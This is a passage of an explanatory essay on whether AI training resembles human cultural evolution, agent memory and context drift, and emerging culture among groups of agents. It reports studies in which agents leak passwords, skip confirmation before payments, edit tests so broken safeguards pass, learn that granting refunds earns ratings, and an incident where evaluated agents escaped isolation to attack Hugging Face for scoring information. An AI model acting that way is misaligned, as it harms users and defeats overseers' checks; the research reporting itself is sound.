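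Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks both routes closely resemble human culture. People work out better ways to teach each other and prepare special materials for their children to learn from. If AIs could do research as well as a person, at a computer's speed and in many copies, he would expect progress to become many times faster. Human cultural change took thousands of years to build up, and he thinks the AI version might take a few years. Pope agrees that the processes are similar, so his reply would have to be about the size of the effect. That is hard to settle from prehistory, because the outcome depends on how much research AI can do without people.

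### Whether an explained event is still evidence

Mowshowitz also objects to Pope's general rule, which is that we should stop citing evolution when we forecast AI progress if we understand what caused the human take-off and that cause is absent from AI development. He replies that this rule would forbid most arguments from past cases. He argues that if civilization had taken millions of years of steady improvement and people had turned out to care mainly about spreading their genes, everyone would count that as some reassurance about AI. Since the opposite happened, he concludes, it must be at least a little worrying.

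Probabilities make the disagreement clearer. Take the idea that optimizers commonly produce agents that outrun them, and give it an even chance at the start. Suppose that a take-off like the human one is 80 per cent likely if the idea is true and 40 per cent likely if it is false. After we learn that the take-off happened, the chance that the idea is true is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 67 per cent

If wasted learning completely explains the take-off, then the take-off was equally likely under both hypotheses, and the chance stays at 50 per cent. So Pope needs the two likelihoods to be exactly equal, which is a lot to claim about one event in prehistory. Mowshowitz is right that the human case is evidence, but it is weak evidence if the likelihoods are close, and measurements of training runs should soon count for more.

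Mowshowitz also thinks Pope's three conditions are stricter than they need to be. In his view, it makes no difference whether anybody builds the inner learner on purpose, and the learner doesn't need billions of times the power of the outer process if it is better at the things that matter. Supervision can also be present and still fail. Natural selection still limits culture, for example, and in the past it kept celibate religious movements small, but Mowshowitz thinks it does this less well now that cultures change so quickly compared with human lifetimes.

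Pope can answer that his conditions describe an exact repeat of the human case, and that other dangers need their own arguments. That defends what he wrote well, but it makes his conclusion less comforting. An agent that does something irreversible on the second day of a ten-day task has acted before training could correct it, even if the ratio between the two levels is far below a billion.

### Animals were already passing on what they learned

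In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit disputes Pope's account of prehistory, listing many ways in which animals pass things on without genes. Young animals imitate their parents, as the ewe's lambs may have done if they watched her at the gate. They also absorb hormones and chemical signals before birth, inherit useful microbes and grow up in surroundings that their parents have altered. Because passing things on in these ways is so useful, Kulveit expects evolution to have produced most of the easy gains long before humans appeared.

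His example is mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it. They make up about 10 per cent of the cells in two regions of the monkey brain, which suggests to him that monkeys can learn a great deal by watching. If apes could learn much more than they passed on, something else must have been missing, perhaps fire, language or a better way of working together.

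Kulveit imagines a world in which any ape that repeats one exact string of 128 binary digits can cast a spell that raises its fitness by half. The apes could easily remember the string, but nothing happens until one of them hits on it, and then everything changes at once. If the human take-off was like this, its suddenness had nothing to do with wasted learning, and AI might stumble on something similar. We also can't find the cause by looking at what is unusual about people today, because thousands of generations have lived with culture and adapted to it. Kulveit gives the example of chihuahuas, which are very unlike wolves, but not because their ancestors had a great reserve of loyalty.

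A reader replied that most of these channels can't carry general knowledge about the world, and that what matters is whether a group learns faster than it forgets. A small model shows why that could matter so much. Let K be what a group knows, r the share that survives from one generation to the next, and g the amount each generation discovers, as a fraction of K. Then

next K = (r + g) × K

If r is 0.95 and g is 0.04, the group loses 1 per cent of its knowledge each generation. If g rises to 0.06, it gains 1 per cent and doubles its knowledge in about 70 generations. So animals could pass on nearly everything they knew for millions of years without accumulating knowledge, until a slight improvement allowed them to. This makes Pope's account more plausible than Kulveit allows, but it leaves open what the improvement was. Kulveit answered that language, the most likely candidate, is the kind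 of invention that can arrive suddenly.

The dates don't settle it either. Neanderthals took up new ways of shaping stone and made glue from birch bark, so one commenter went too far in claiming that their stone tools had not advanced at all in 500,000 years, and in inferring that *Homo sapiens* alone could keep adding to what it knew. Another pointed out that early *Homo sapiens* was only moderately better equipped than its relatives, and that the dramatic change came with farming, which people invented independently in about six places within the last 12,000 years. If passing on knowledge were enough, it is unclear why farming took nearly 300,000 years to appear. A common explanation, which doesn't involve brains, is the warmer and steadier climate after the last ice age.

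Kulveit is right that Pope claims to know too much about what started human culture. He accepts that this uncertainty is just as much a problem for anyone who uses the human case to predict a sudden take-off in AI. It also doesn't change the calculation for R1-Zero, because whatever the cause, people had 20 years to learn between two steps of selection and R1-Zero had about a minute.

### Byrnes on judging ideas

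In 2025 the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argued that Pope had concentrated on the wrong part of culture, the passing on of ideas. Progress also requires people to pick out the good ideas and build on them, over and over. Language models already take in human knowledge very well, but Byrnes thought the ones then publicly available were much weaker at permanently discarding mistaken ideas and building on the rest.

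Byrnes's main example is mathematics. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. For most of history, mathematicians had no computer to check their proofs, but they could tell well enough whether an idea made sense. AI can improve in a similar way where software can check the result, as in chess or formal proofs. Byrnes thinks a larger change will come when AI can judge its own ideas in fields such as law, military strategy or running a business, where no such software exists.

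R1-Zero's training fits this description, since it depended on problems whose answers a program could check. Guo and colleagues say reliable scores are hard to construct for tasks such as writing. For such tasks, they relied on examples prepared by people and used only a few hundred updates of reinforcement learning.

In a discussion of his post, Pope said that a model can teach itself in any field where it recognises good work more easily than it produces it. It can write many answers, keep the best and train on them. Byrnes accepts this but adds that a person's judgement also improves with practice, even if nobody supplies the right answers.

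The two also disagree about the bioengineering example. If the supply of new data limited progress, people could roughly track an AI's advance by counting its experiments. Byrnes calls experiments the fuel and judgement the engine and steering wheel. Some scientists get far more out of an experiment than others, and many discoveries need no new experiment because the data are already published, but nobody has analysed them well. An AI with good judgement could therefore get far ahead before anyone could tell from its experiments.

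The ten-day agent shows that AI can now test ideas, drop the bad ones and build on the rest within a single project. But its task was to reproduce a published result, which it could check its work against, so this is weaker evidence about research where nobody knows the answer.

### A designer who comes back after 100,000 years

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, so he uses a story instead. A minor goddess called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. She gives them brains that learn, along with feelings such as pain and a liking for sweet food, and tests the design in Africa until it works. She then leaves, and returns in 2025 to find people eating ice cream, playing video games all day, taking drugs to reduce the appetite she gave them and using contraception.

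In the story, Ev stands for the programmers and a person's lifetime of learning stands for the training of an AI. The story doesn't depend on an outer process a billion times slower than the inner one, so Pope's arithmetic doesn't apply to it. Ev designed people's feelings in detail and was still surprised by what they came to want, because they kept inventing things that had not existed during her tests. Byrnes expects AIs that can invent new things to surprise their developers in the same way. Treating ancient and modern people as separate training runs doesn't help the objection much either, since Ev designed the feelings that guided both.

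The 100,000 years matter a great deal. If Ev had come back every 20 years, she would have seen beer thousands of years before ice cream, and she could have adjusted her design. Byrnes raises this objection and says that close supervision "really changes the mental image", but he doubts that such supervision will last. An AI that runs a company has to keep working things out in fields its developers never tested, and he thinks it would be a mistake to assume that people will always check each step just because they mostly do today.

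That is a forecast about how companies will use AI, and we can't learn from evolution or Ev whether it is right. It also changes which delay matters. Pope mainly compares how often a brain learns with how often selection acts, while the danger in Byrnes's story depends on how long the agents can go on inventing things before anyone checks on them.

### How far Pope's objection reaches

Pope's case is strongest for the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text written by people. The model does nothing between updates except make predictions, and each wrong prediction contributes to the next update. His case is nearly as strong for reinforcement learning on short problems. For agents that work for days, its strength depends on how often developers choose to score the work and replace the weights.

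He is also right that we can't infer the size of any AI take-off from the size of the human one. A factor of 100,000, even if it were accurate, would measure how much learning used to be lost when people died. But his claim that evolution provides no evidence at all is too strong, for the reason Mowshowitz gives.

The objection is about speed, so it doesn't address Soares's other argument, that a model's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good intentions. DeepSeek could update its model's weights every 69 seconds, but the model still mixed languages in its reasoning. DeepSeek could fix this because anyone who read that reasoning could see the problem. Frequent updates would not help with a fault that appeared only in situations the developers had never tried.

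Pope's comparison also applies only during training. Kulveit suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat to check whether the model has retained it. A person would remember the explanation, but the model keeps nothing from the first conversation, much as Pope's animals, when they died, lost everything they had learned.

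## Models that learn in use while their weights stay fixed

Many AI agents now save notes to keep some of what they would otherwise lose when a conversation ends. Their behaviour can change a good deal over days or weeks of work, even though their weights stay fixed.

### What an agent keeps overnight

Apart from its weights, a model has only its context window to work from, which is the text it can read at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the output of its tools. If the window fills up, the software usually replaces the older text with a summary, which is called compaction. A new session starts with a new window. To carry something over, an agent can write notes to a file, which the software loads into the window next time. It can also save a program it has written, which, unlike a note, it can use without rereading.

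*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that works on a software developer's own computer and keeps its memory in plain text files. The developer asks it for a script to check that some services are running. Spread over three days, the example might go like this.

On Monday the agent reads the services' settings, which include passwords, and tries several commands before it has a working script. The developer mentions that the passwords must stay private. The agent saves the script and a note on how to run it, but the note doesn't mention the passwords. On Tuesday it does routine work on other services and adds more notes. On Wednesday the developer asks for the check. The agent finds its note, follows it and prints the passwords in its report.

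| End of session | Still there the next day | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The script and the note on running it | The failed attempts, the reasons for the design and the warning about passwords |
| Tuesday | Monday's files and new notes on other services | The rest of Tuesday's conversation |
| Wednesday | All the notes, and a report with passwords in it | The agent's reasons for printing them |

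Nobody attacked the agent, and its weights did not change. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that as the agent's notes accumulate, they draw its attention away from safety instructions, and that weeks of routine work with settings make handling passwords seem normal.

### How text can do the work of new weights

OpenAI researchers showed in 2020 that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. If the prompt repeats each of several words in capitals, the model will probably repeat the next word in capitals too. By 2023 groups led by Akyürek, von Oswald and Dai had argued that simplified versions of such models do something like gradient descent as they read the examples.

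In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) found a more general connection. A language model consists of blocks, each with two main parts. Attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token, and an ordinary network of weights then processes the result. The context therefore affects this network only by changing its input, and Dherin and colleagues proved that changing the input has the same effect as a certain change to the network's weights.

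Single numbers are enough to show why. Let W be a weight, a the number that attention passes on when there is no context, and a′ the number it passes on when there is. The change in the weight, ΔW, has to satisfy

(W + ΔW) × a = W × a′, so ΔW = W × (a′ − a) / a

If W is 4, a is 2 without the context and a′ is 3 with it, then ΔW is 4 × (3 − 2)/2 = 2. The old weight with the context gives 4 × 3 = 12, and the new weight without the context gives the same result, 6 × 2 = 12. In a real block, a is a list of numbers and W is a large grid, so many different changes to W would work. The theorem gives a formula for the smallest one.

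This change is mathematically equivalent to what the computer does, but the computer never makes it. Dherin and colleagues checked the equivalence on a ten-layer model that had learned to fit simple linear functions, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. When they also trained a model on the same examples by real gradient descent, its errors fell in much the same way and its weights moved in similar directions.

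The theorem doesn't explain why in-context learning is useful, because it holds for any text, including nonsense. The paper also acknowledges that any series of weight changes can be rewritten as gradient descent on some measure of error. The comparison with real training is better evidence, but it comes from small models and a very simple task. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to more realistic blocks and to every position in the text, but again tests it only on simple regression.

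The equivalent weight change is different for each token. If another token has an a of 1 and an a′ of 3, ΔW is 4 × 2/1 = 8, so no single set of new weights reproduces the context's effect exactly. When the text is no longer in the window, a′ returns to a and ΔW to zero, so the weights contain nothing to correct. But while the text is there, the model may behave like one with different weights. A developer who tests a model only with a nearly empty window has therefore not tested how it behaves after a week's work.

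### Drift within a long session

Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that narrow sets of bad examples in a model's prompt could produce broad misbehaviour, much as training on insecure code did in the experiment by Owain Evans and his colleagues. Ordinary work contains few such examples, so its effects on a model need to be tested separately.

For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions, mostly in software development, from users of coding agents. Their main test used one session of 9,643 steps. They copied it at 12 points and questioned each copy, so that the questions could not affect the session itself. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of the same length. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the manner of a standard assistant. A model might depart from that manner by choosing Python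 as its favourite programming language after the real session, when it would normally deny having a favourite.

Of 23 models from ten organisations, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the meaningless text. Among the models the team added in September 2026, Opus 5 lost 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly changed.

The difference was already there at the first checkpoint and did not grow afterwards, and shuffled text or text from an unrelated session had a similar effect, so the agent doesn't seem to be slowly learning a new character. The size of the effect also depends on the judge. When five judges scored a wider set of sessions, their scores differed even on the direction of the average change. A preference for Python is also harmless. The results on correction are more useful. Compaction made almost no difference on average over 169 cases, but one reminder of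 about 78 tokens restored the usual manner in nearly every model the team tested.

A change in a model's goal would matter more than a change in its manner. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues had models manage an imaginary fund's investments. They told the models to maximise profit, while a stream of messages urged them to put the environment first. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, gradually shifted towards the environmental goal. The newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept to profit almost perfectly for 30 steps.

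After GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 steps, the researchers let the newer models take over with its whole history in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to following the instructions. In a second simulation, where the models decided the order in which hospital patients would see a doctor, most of them recovered, so whether a model recovers depends a good deal on the task.

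A model's own history can have the same effect. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched. New instructions are the quickest way to correct a model whose weights are frozen, but they can fail if the record of its earlier actions stays in the context window.

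### Harmless work and fewer refusals

Agents that keep a memory can carry such effects from one session to the next. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that saved short lessons from their tasks and retrieved up to three relevant ones at each later step. The lessons came only from harmless tasks, such as finding things on websites or doing simulated household jobs. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests and counted how many the agents carried out.

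The lessons also made the prompt longer, and length alone can make models less reliable. As a control, the researchers removed the lessons and lengthened the general instructions by the same amount. The table shows the share of harmful requests that five of the models carried out in a web browser.

| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Same length, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
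| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

So the content of the lessons was the main reason the agents became less safe. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which an agent had changed from safe to unsafe behaviour, and found that most of the lessons involved were instructions for completing tasks. A lesson on how to fill in a web form also helps an agent fill in a harmful one, and it contains nothing about when to stop. Adding memories of refusing harmful tasks reduced the problem, but the agents then also refused some harmless tasks.

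Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger drop in refusals in an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a set of ordinary programming problems three times and summarised the strategies that had helped. With these summaries in its prompt, it refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The baseline agent had no memory at all, so the longer prompt could have caused part of the drop, although the control in Zhao's experiment suggests that this part was small.

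The change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it on ten questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then became much worse. Its logs showed that shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. Thorndike's cats learned in much the same way but had to repeat their success many times, whereas the agent needed only one rating because it could write down a general rule.

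Failures can increase over time for reasons other than memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant on 1,867 real messages from a mailbox at Enron, an American energy company, as it approached its collapse. Failures such as leaking private information accumulated, but they also accumulated for an assistant with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. The researchers therefore saved copies of the memory at different points and tested the assistant with each copy on the same questions. Failures due to memory still became more common as the memory grew. The order of the earlier tasks made little difference.

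### Permission that outlives its occasion

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to single remarks by users. They gave agents minor coding jobs, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent saved a note about this. In a new session, with the note loaded, the agent received a task with much higher stakes, such as making a large payment, where asking the user or making a simple check would have revealed a problem.

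Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1 per cent of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet did so in 66 to 81 per cent of runs, depending on the set of tasks, and Opus in 35 to 58 per cent. The notes came only from coding jobs, but they had about as much effect on everyday tasks as on coding tasks.

One reason agents skip checks is that their notes are broader than what the user said. Suppose an agent is right to delete files without asking, but one task in five is more serious and requires a check. If it follows the note "delete files without asking" exactly, it will make no mistakes. If the note is only "don't ask", it will wrongly skip the check on the more serious tasks, which are one in five. A judge model rated 93 per cent of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. But the notes aren't the whole explanation. When the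 researchers loaded the full original conversation instead, the two models still skipped the check in 10 to 60 per cent of runs, so they also read too much into the user's exact words.

The effects of requests about feedback spread in the same way. After users described a painful event and asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the weaker of two poems 55 per cent of the time when it was presented as the user's, up from 21 per cent. After users complained about uncritical feedback, Opus 4.7 found flaws in about 60 per cent of sound arguments, up from about 1 per cent.

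In the most worrying result, the agents first did ten jobs in which the program was right and its test was out of date, so the proper repair was to update the test. They then worked on programs with correct tests but broken safeguards, including one whose permission check gave unknown users administrator rights. In 33 of 60 runs, agents with notes from the earlier jobs changed the test so that it passed despite this fault, compared with none of 15 runs without notes.

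More capable models are not reliably better at this. Notes from the same ten jobs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29 to 74 per cent on a separate set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. They raised the rate for Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, only from 18 to 19 per cent. Liang and colleagues tested mostly Claude models and designed their high-stakes tasks to provoke harmful behaviour, so these rates don't show how often ordinary users will encounter the problem.

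The evidence conflicts on which kind of memory is safest. In most of Liang's comparisons, agents did worse with their own notes than with full transcripts. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports nearly the reverse for assistants that remember facts about their users. Those with detailed memories of past events became more willing to help with harmful requests, while one that stored more abstract memories changed least. The two studies measure different failures. A short summary loses the conditions attached to a permission, whereas a detailed memory may supply more material that makes a harmful request look reasonable.

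Saved programs carry a similar risk. Shao and colleagues gave agents a harmless task for which they might write a tool, then a similar task in which careless use of the tool could do damage. For example, a tool that unpacks archive files can do harm if someone supplies an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the second task went wrong in an average of 65.5 per cent of cases. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the checks the new situation required.

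### Models that change their weights as they read

Some researchers want models to store what they read in their weights. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), a model predicts each next token of the text it is reading and adjusts its weights according to its errors, as in the first stage of ordinary training. It doesn't have to look back over the whole text for every new token, so with 128,000 tokens it runs 2.7 times as fast as a standard model that does. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) presents a related method that writes information from the prompt into "fast weights" before the model starts its answer.

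*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), the basis of Google's work in this area, treats a model as a set of learning processes inside one another. It presents HOPE, a module that partly modifies itself, and reports promising results in continual learning, which means learning new things over time without restarting training. *VisionHOPE* (2026) applies the idea to models that process images. These are research systems, and their results are not evidence that any widely used assistant learns this way.

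These systems do bear on Pope's objection. His first condition is a training signal that takes no account of what people value, and next-token prediction on whatever text comes along meets it. The 2025 system uses its main training to find starting weights from which the model will learn well in use, so developers are building an inner learner on purpose. But Pope also requires the inner process to have billions of times the optimizing power of the outer one, and learning from one long document provides far less. Developers can also restore the starting weights before the next document.

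Correction would be harder if models kept the changes in their weights. Shao and colleagues also studied models that trained themselves on tasks they had made up, which permanently altered their weights. All of them became less safe, and the decline was gradual in the runs the team followed closely. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to only 62.75 per cent, still below its rate before self-training. Developers can go back to a saved copy of the old weights, but they lose everything useful the model has learned since.

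### Reading, resetting and deleting

Agents that keep notes and save programs gain ability outside gradient descent, as Soares predicted. The experiments support him in one respect, because behaviour that developers had trained into the models weakened as the agents learned from harmless work. But the experiments are not evidence for the large jump in ability that he also expected.

A context window limits how much an agent can use at once. At the speed assumed earlier, an agent that worked for ten days would write about 43 million tokens, and a window of 128,000 tokens would hold 0.3 per cent of them. The agent would have to summarise the rest, save it as code or search through it. Human culture grew despite similar limits because people divided up knowledge and, as Byrnes stresses, discarded bad ideas and built on good ones. A single agent has to do all of this through the same window,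 with a model that doesn't improve.

The memory is also much easier to correct than culture. Natural selection could not make a village forget how to milk cows, but a developer can delete an agent's notes in seconds, without retraining the model. In a set of 40 cases that Shao and colleagues wrote by hand, leading models often repeated whatever had earned good ratings, against the interests of the user or the company. None of the models did this in any of the cases without the memories, so deleting them would have removed the fault at once. Telling the agents to treat their memories as references and not as rules reduced the average rate of such failures only from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. Deleting all the memories works better, but users want agents to remember things.

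Most of the correction lag is therefore likely to be in detection. A person reading the notes could probably spot a rule about refunds. But Liang and colleagues found that how broad a note looked did not consistently predict how unsafely an agent would act on it, so a reviewer who approved only narrow notes could still miss dangerous ones. Testing is more reliable. Unlike Trut's team with their foxes, developers can copy an agent with its whole memory, put the copy in a simulated situation that would be dangerous in reality, and then delete it.

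Software can also check memories just before the agent uses them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares a request with the memories the agent has retrieved for it, checking, for example, whether they concern the same person. In two sets of tests, it caught 97.0 and 98.4 per cent of the failures caused by memory before the agent replied. Its value also depends on how many harmless replies it interrupts, since a monitor that stopped every reply would catch every failure.

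None of these methods undoes what an agent has already done. If it has sent a payment to the wrong account or printed a password, deleting the note only stops it from doing so again. If the agent has shared the note with other agents, the developer has to find their copies too.

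## Groups of AI agents that pass on what they learn

One agent's note can help another agent that starts work the next day, even if both have the same fixed weights. If the second agent improves the note and leaves it for a third, the group can learn things that no single agent had time to work out. That would be a form of cumulative culture, and it could let the group change much more between two rounds of training than one agent with its own notes.

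### A test for cumulative culture

Copying alone is not enough. A later agent has to start from what an earlier one found, improve on it and pass on the improved version, with no change to anyone's weights in between. The group should also do better than the same agents would have done separately, because otherwise the copying added nothing. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, put this last condition into a formula:

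ΔJ(C) = J_social(C) − J_solo(C)

J is a group's average performance, and C is the total number of tokens its members have used. Agents in the social group can look at each other's work, and agents in the solo group can't. ΔJ is the social group's J minus the solo group's J at the same C. If each group has used 10 million tokens, and the social group gets 62 per cent of its tasks right and the solo group 60 per cent, ΔJ is 2 percentage points. Both groups have the same number of members and use the same number of tokens, so a positive ΔJ can't come merely from having more agents at work.

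### Conventions that nobody chose

Groups of language models can settle on a shared habit without being told to. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had agents play a naming game. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each of them chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had access to the results of its own last five games, but its instructions didn't mention a group.

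With three of the four models, groups of 24 agents agreed on a single letter within about 15 rounds. Groups using Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 also agreed, at a similar speed.

Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents started with no preference. When Llama 3.1 could choose only between Q and M, it picked M 50.8 per cent of the time in its first game, which is not statistically different from chance. But an agent that had played M, then Q, and failed to match its partner both times went back to M in 84.8 per cent of cases. An agent that had played Q, then M, and failed both times went back to Q in only 45.1 per cent. By the third game, agents chose M 56.3 per cent of the time. Each additional choice of M made other agents more likely to encounter M and adopt it. Testing agents one at a time, with empty memories, would not have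 revealed this bias.

The team then took groups that had already agreed on one letter and added agents that always used the other. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 per cent for one model to 67 per cent for another. The model with the lowest threshold played in groups of 48, so one such agent was enough. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

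Critics objected that such behaviour is indistinguishable from data leakage, since the models may have read about these games in training. Ashery's group answered them in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), but accepted that more work is needed. Leakage could explain why the models know how to coordinate, but it less obviously explains a preference for M that appears only in the third game. Either way, M is no better than Q, so the custom the agents acquired had nothing in it to improve.

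### Do groups build on earlier solutions?

In 2024 Vallinder and Hughes had AI agents play a game in which how well they did depended on how generous they were to each other. In each of ten generations, the better half of the agents survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative and earned more, while those built on GPT-4o became less cooperative. Gemini 1.5 showed no reliable improvement. The experiment had no comparison group in which survival was random, so strategies may have drifted in one direction each time an agent rewrote them, regardless of which agents survived.

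Jha and colleagues ran five agents at a time and included a comparison group. Each agent kept skill files (written instructions for doing a task) and practised on the same 100 exercises for 49 rounds. It could revise its own files or copy another agent's, and was rewarded only for its own results. The researchers then tested the files on 200 new exercises.

By the end, 83 per cent of the files that GPT-OSS-120B agents were using had been revised by one agent, then copied and revised again by another. For GLM-5.3-Flash the figure was 57 per cent. Although agents built on each other's work, ΔJ was only 0.14 percentage points for GPT-OSS and 0.98 for GLM, and neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero.

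Copying also reduced variety. The five final files in a GPT-OSS group usually all descended from one early revision, whereas those of agents working alone descended from nearly five. A simpler experiment, in which ten agents chose repeatedly among 25 options with unknown payoffs, showed that copying can help the copier but do little for the group. In 93 per cent of the cases where GPT-OSS-20B copied a choice, that choice was better than any the agent had found for itself. But agents that could watch each other earned about half as much per token as agents that couldn't.

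The agents in groups stopped trying new options, and some models spent so many tokens deciding whom to copy that they had none left to act. Fixing either problem did not give the groups a reliable advantage over solo agents. A simple algorithm did benefit from watching others, so useful information was available. Copying should help a group keep what it knows, but here it also slowed discovery.

The timing of observations made a difference. GLM agents that spread four observations over the whole run finished about 3 points above solo agents, probably because other agents had produced something worth copying by the time of the later observations. Jha's solo agents also kept their files throughout, so they had less to gain from sharing than learners who lose everything when they die.

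*AgentGA* (2026) comes closer to that situation. It starts a series of fresh agents on programming competitions and gives them the files of earlier agents. The scores show the average percentage of human competitors that each arrangement beat:

| Arrangement | Human competitors beaten |
|---|---|
| One agent in one long conversation | 61.2% |
| Fresh agents that inherit nothing, stopped early | 65.8% |
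| Fresh agents that inherit nothing, full budget | 67.3% |
| Fresh agents that inherit earlier agents' files | 71.1% |

Inheritance therefore added about four or five points, though the researchers are less certain of this step than of the overall trend. More than half the gain over a single agent may have come from making several fresh attempts and keeping the best.

In *GlossoGen* (2026), groups of agents invented languages and passed some of them on to new agents, including agents unable to construct them alone. The paper concludes that current models have the "requisite ingredients" for cumulative culture, but not that they already have it. *TerraLingua* (2026) claims that agents in a simulated world did develop cumulative culture. They extended earlier creations and wrote down rules when resources, mental limits and shared objects were suitably balanced. Under other conditions, their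 societies collapsed or stopped developing.

In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave three agents no memory except a shared store of text that steadily decayed. The agents cooperated to maintain the store and kept producing elaborate writing. This is good evidence that a tradition can outlast its members' memories, but elaborate writing isn't necessarily a better solution to any problem.

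Shared memory also preserves mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes research on "memory contagion", in which a biased evaluator misjudges stored attempts and the bias reaches later agents that use the same memory. The researchers found no safe level of contamination. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a similar cycle in single agents, where a wrong lesson shapes the next attempt and the agent then draws the same lesson from that attempt.

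### Moltbook and a German wiki

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, looked like a place where a culture might develop. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 of them for a month and found that the agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others.

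Agents on Moltbook can vote for each other's posts, which could help good ideas spread. According to research cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), a tenth of the posts received 96.64 per cent of the votes. But votes measure popularity, and a popular post's advice may not have helped anyone who followed it. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) considers whether the activity is a thin imitation of human social media, without sustained exchange. To show that knowledge accumulates among the agents, researchers would have to find later agents solving problems that earlier ones could not.

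In June 2026, agents with a practical use for each other's knowledge left a better record. In an OpenAI test, they had to answer a series of timed questions about public statistics, and they found a small German wiki they could edit. Agents that had reached the fourth question wrote down what it was and how they had answered it, so that others still on the second could prepare. Each agent ran for an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards, but the typical page stayed up for about 15 days.

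De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, reconstructed what each agent could see before it wrote. They found that agents copied roughly in proportion to what was in view. If a fifth of the recent edits were on one page, a newcomer chose that page about a fifth of the time. When there were two ways to write the same thing, A and B, the chance of an agent choosing A was

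P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) × ρ

Here ρ is the share of A on the page, μ_A is the chance that an agent writes A after seeing only B, and μ_B is the chance that it writes B after seeing only A. For example, some agents called the fourth round R4 and others called it #4. An agent that saw only #4 wrote R4 about 5 per cent of the time. If A is R4, μ_B is 4 per cent and R4 makes up 80 per cent of the uses on a page, P is 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.8, or about 78 per cent.

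The formula does not depend on which form is better. Similar models, which also leave out quality, reproduce how the agents gathered on certain pages and how they named themselves. Popular elements of names changed from day to day, much as pop songs do. Nobody built an index, although it would have helped everyone, and 88 per cent of the pages had no link leading to them. If a generation lasted two hours, the busiest week had room for 84 generations, which would take people about 2,350 years. However, De Marzo and colleagues did not study the quality of the answers, so agents may have been more selective about those than about names and wording.

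### The message board of July 2026

The following month, other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents worked together. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest, in an evaluation of hacking skills. About 1,200 of them came to share a message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack, mainly hoping to learn how the evaluation would score them.

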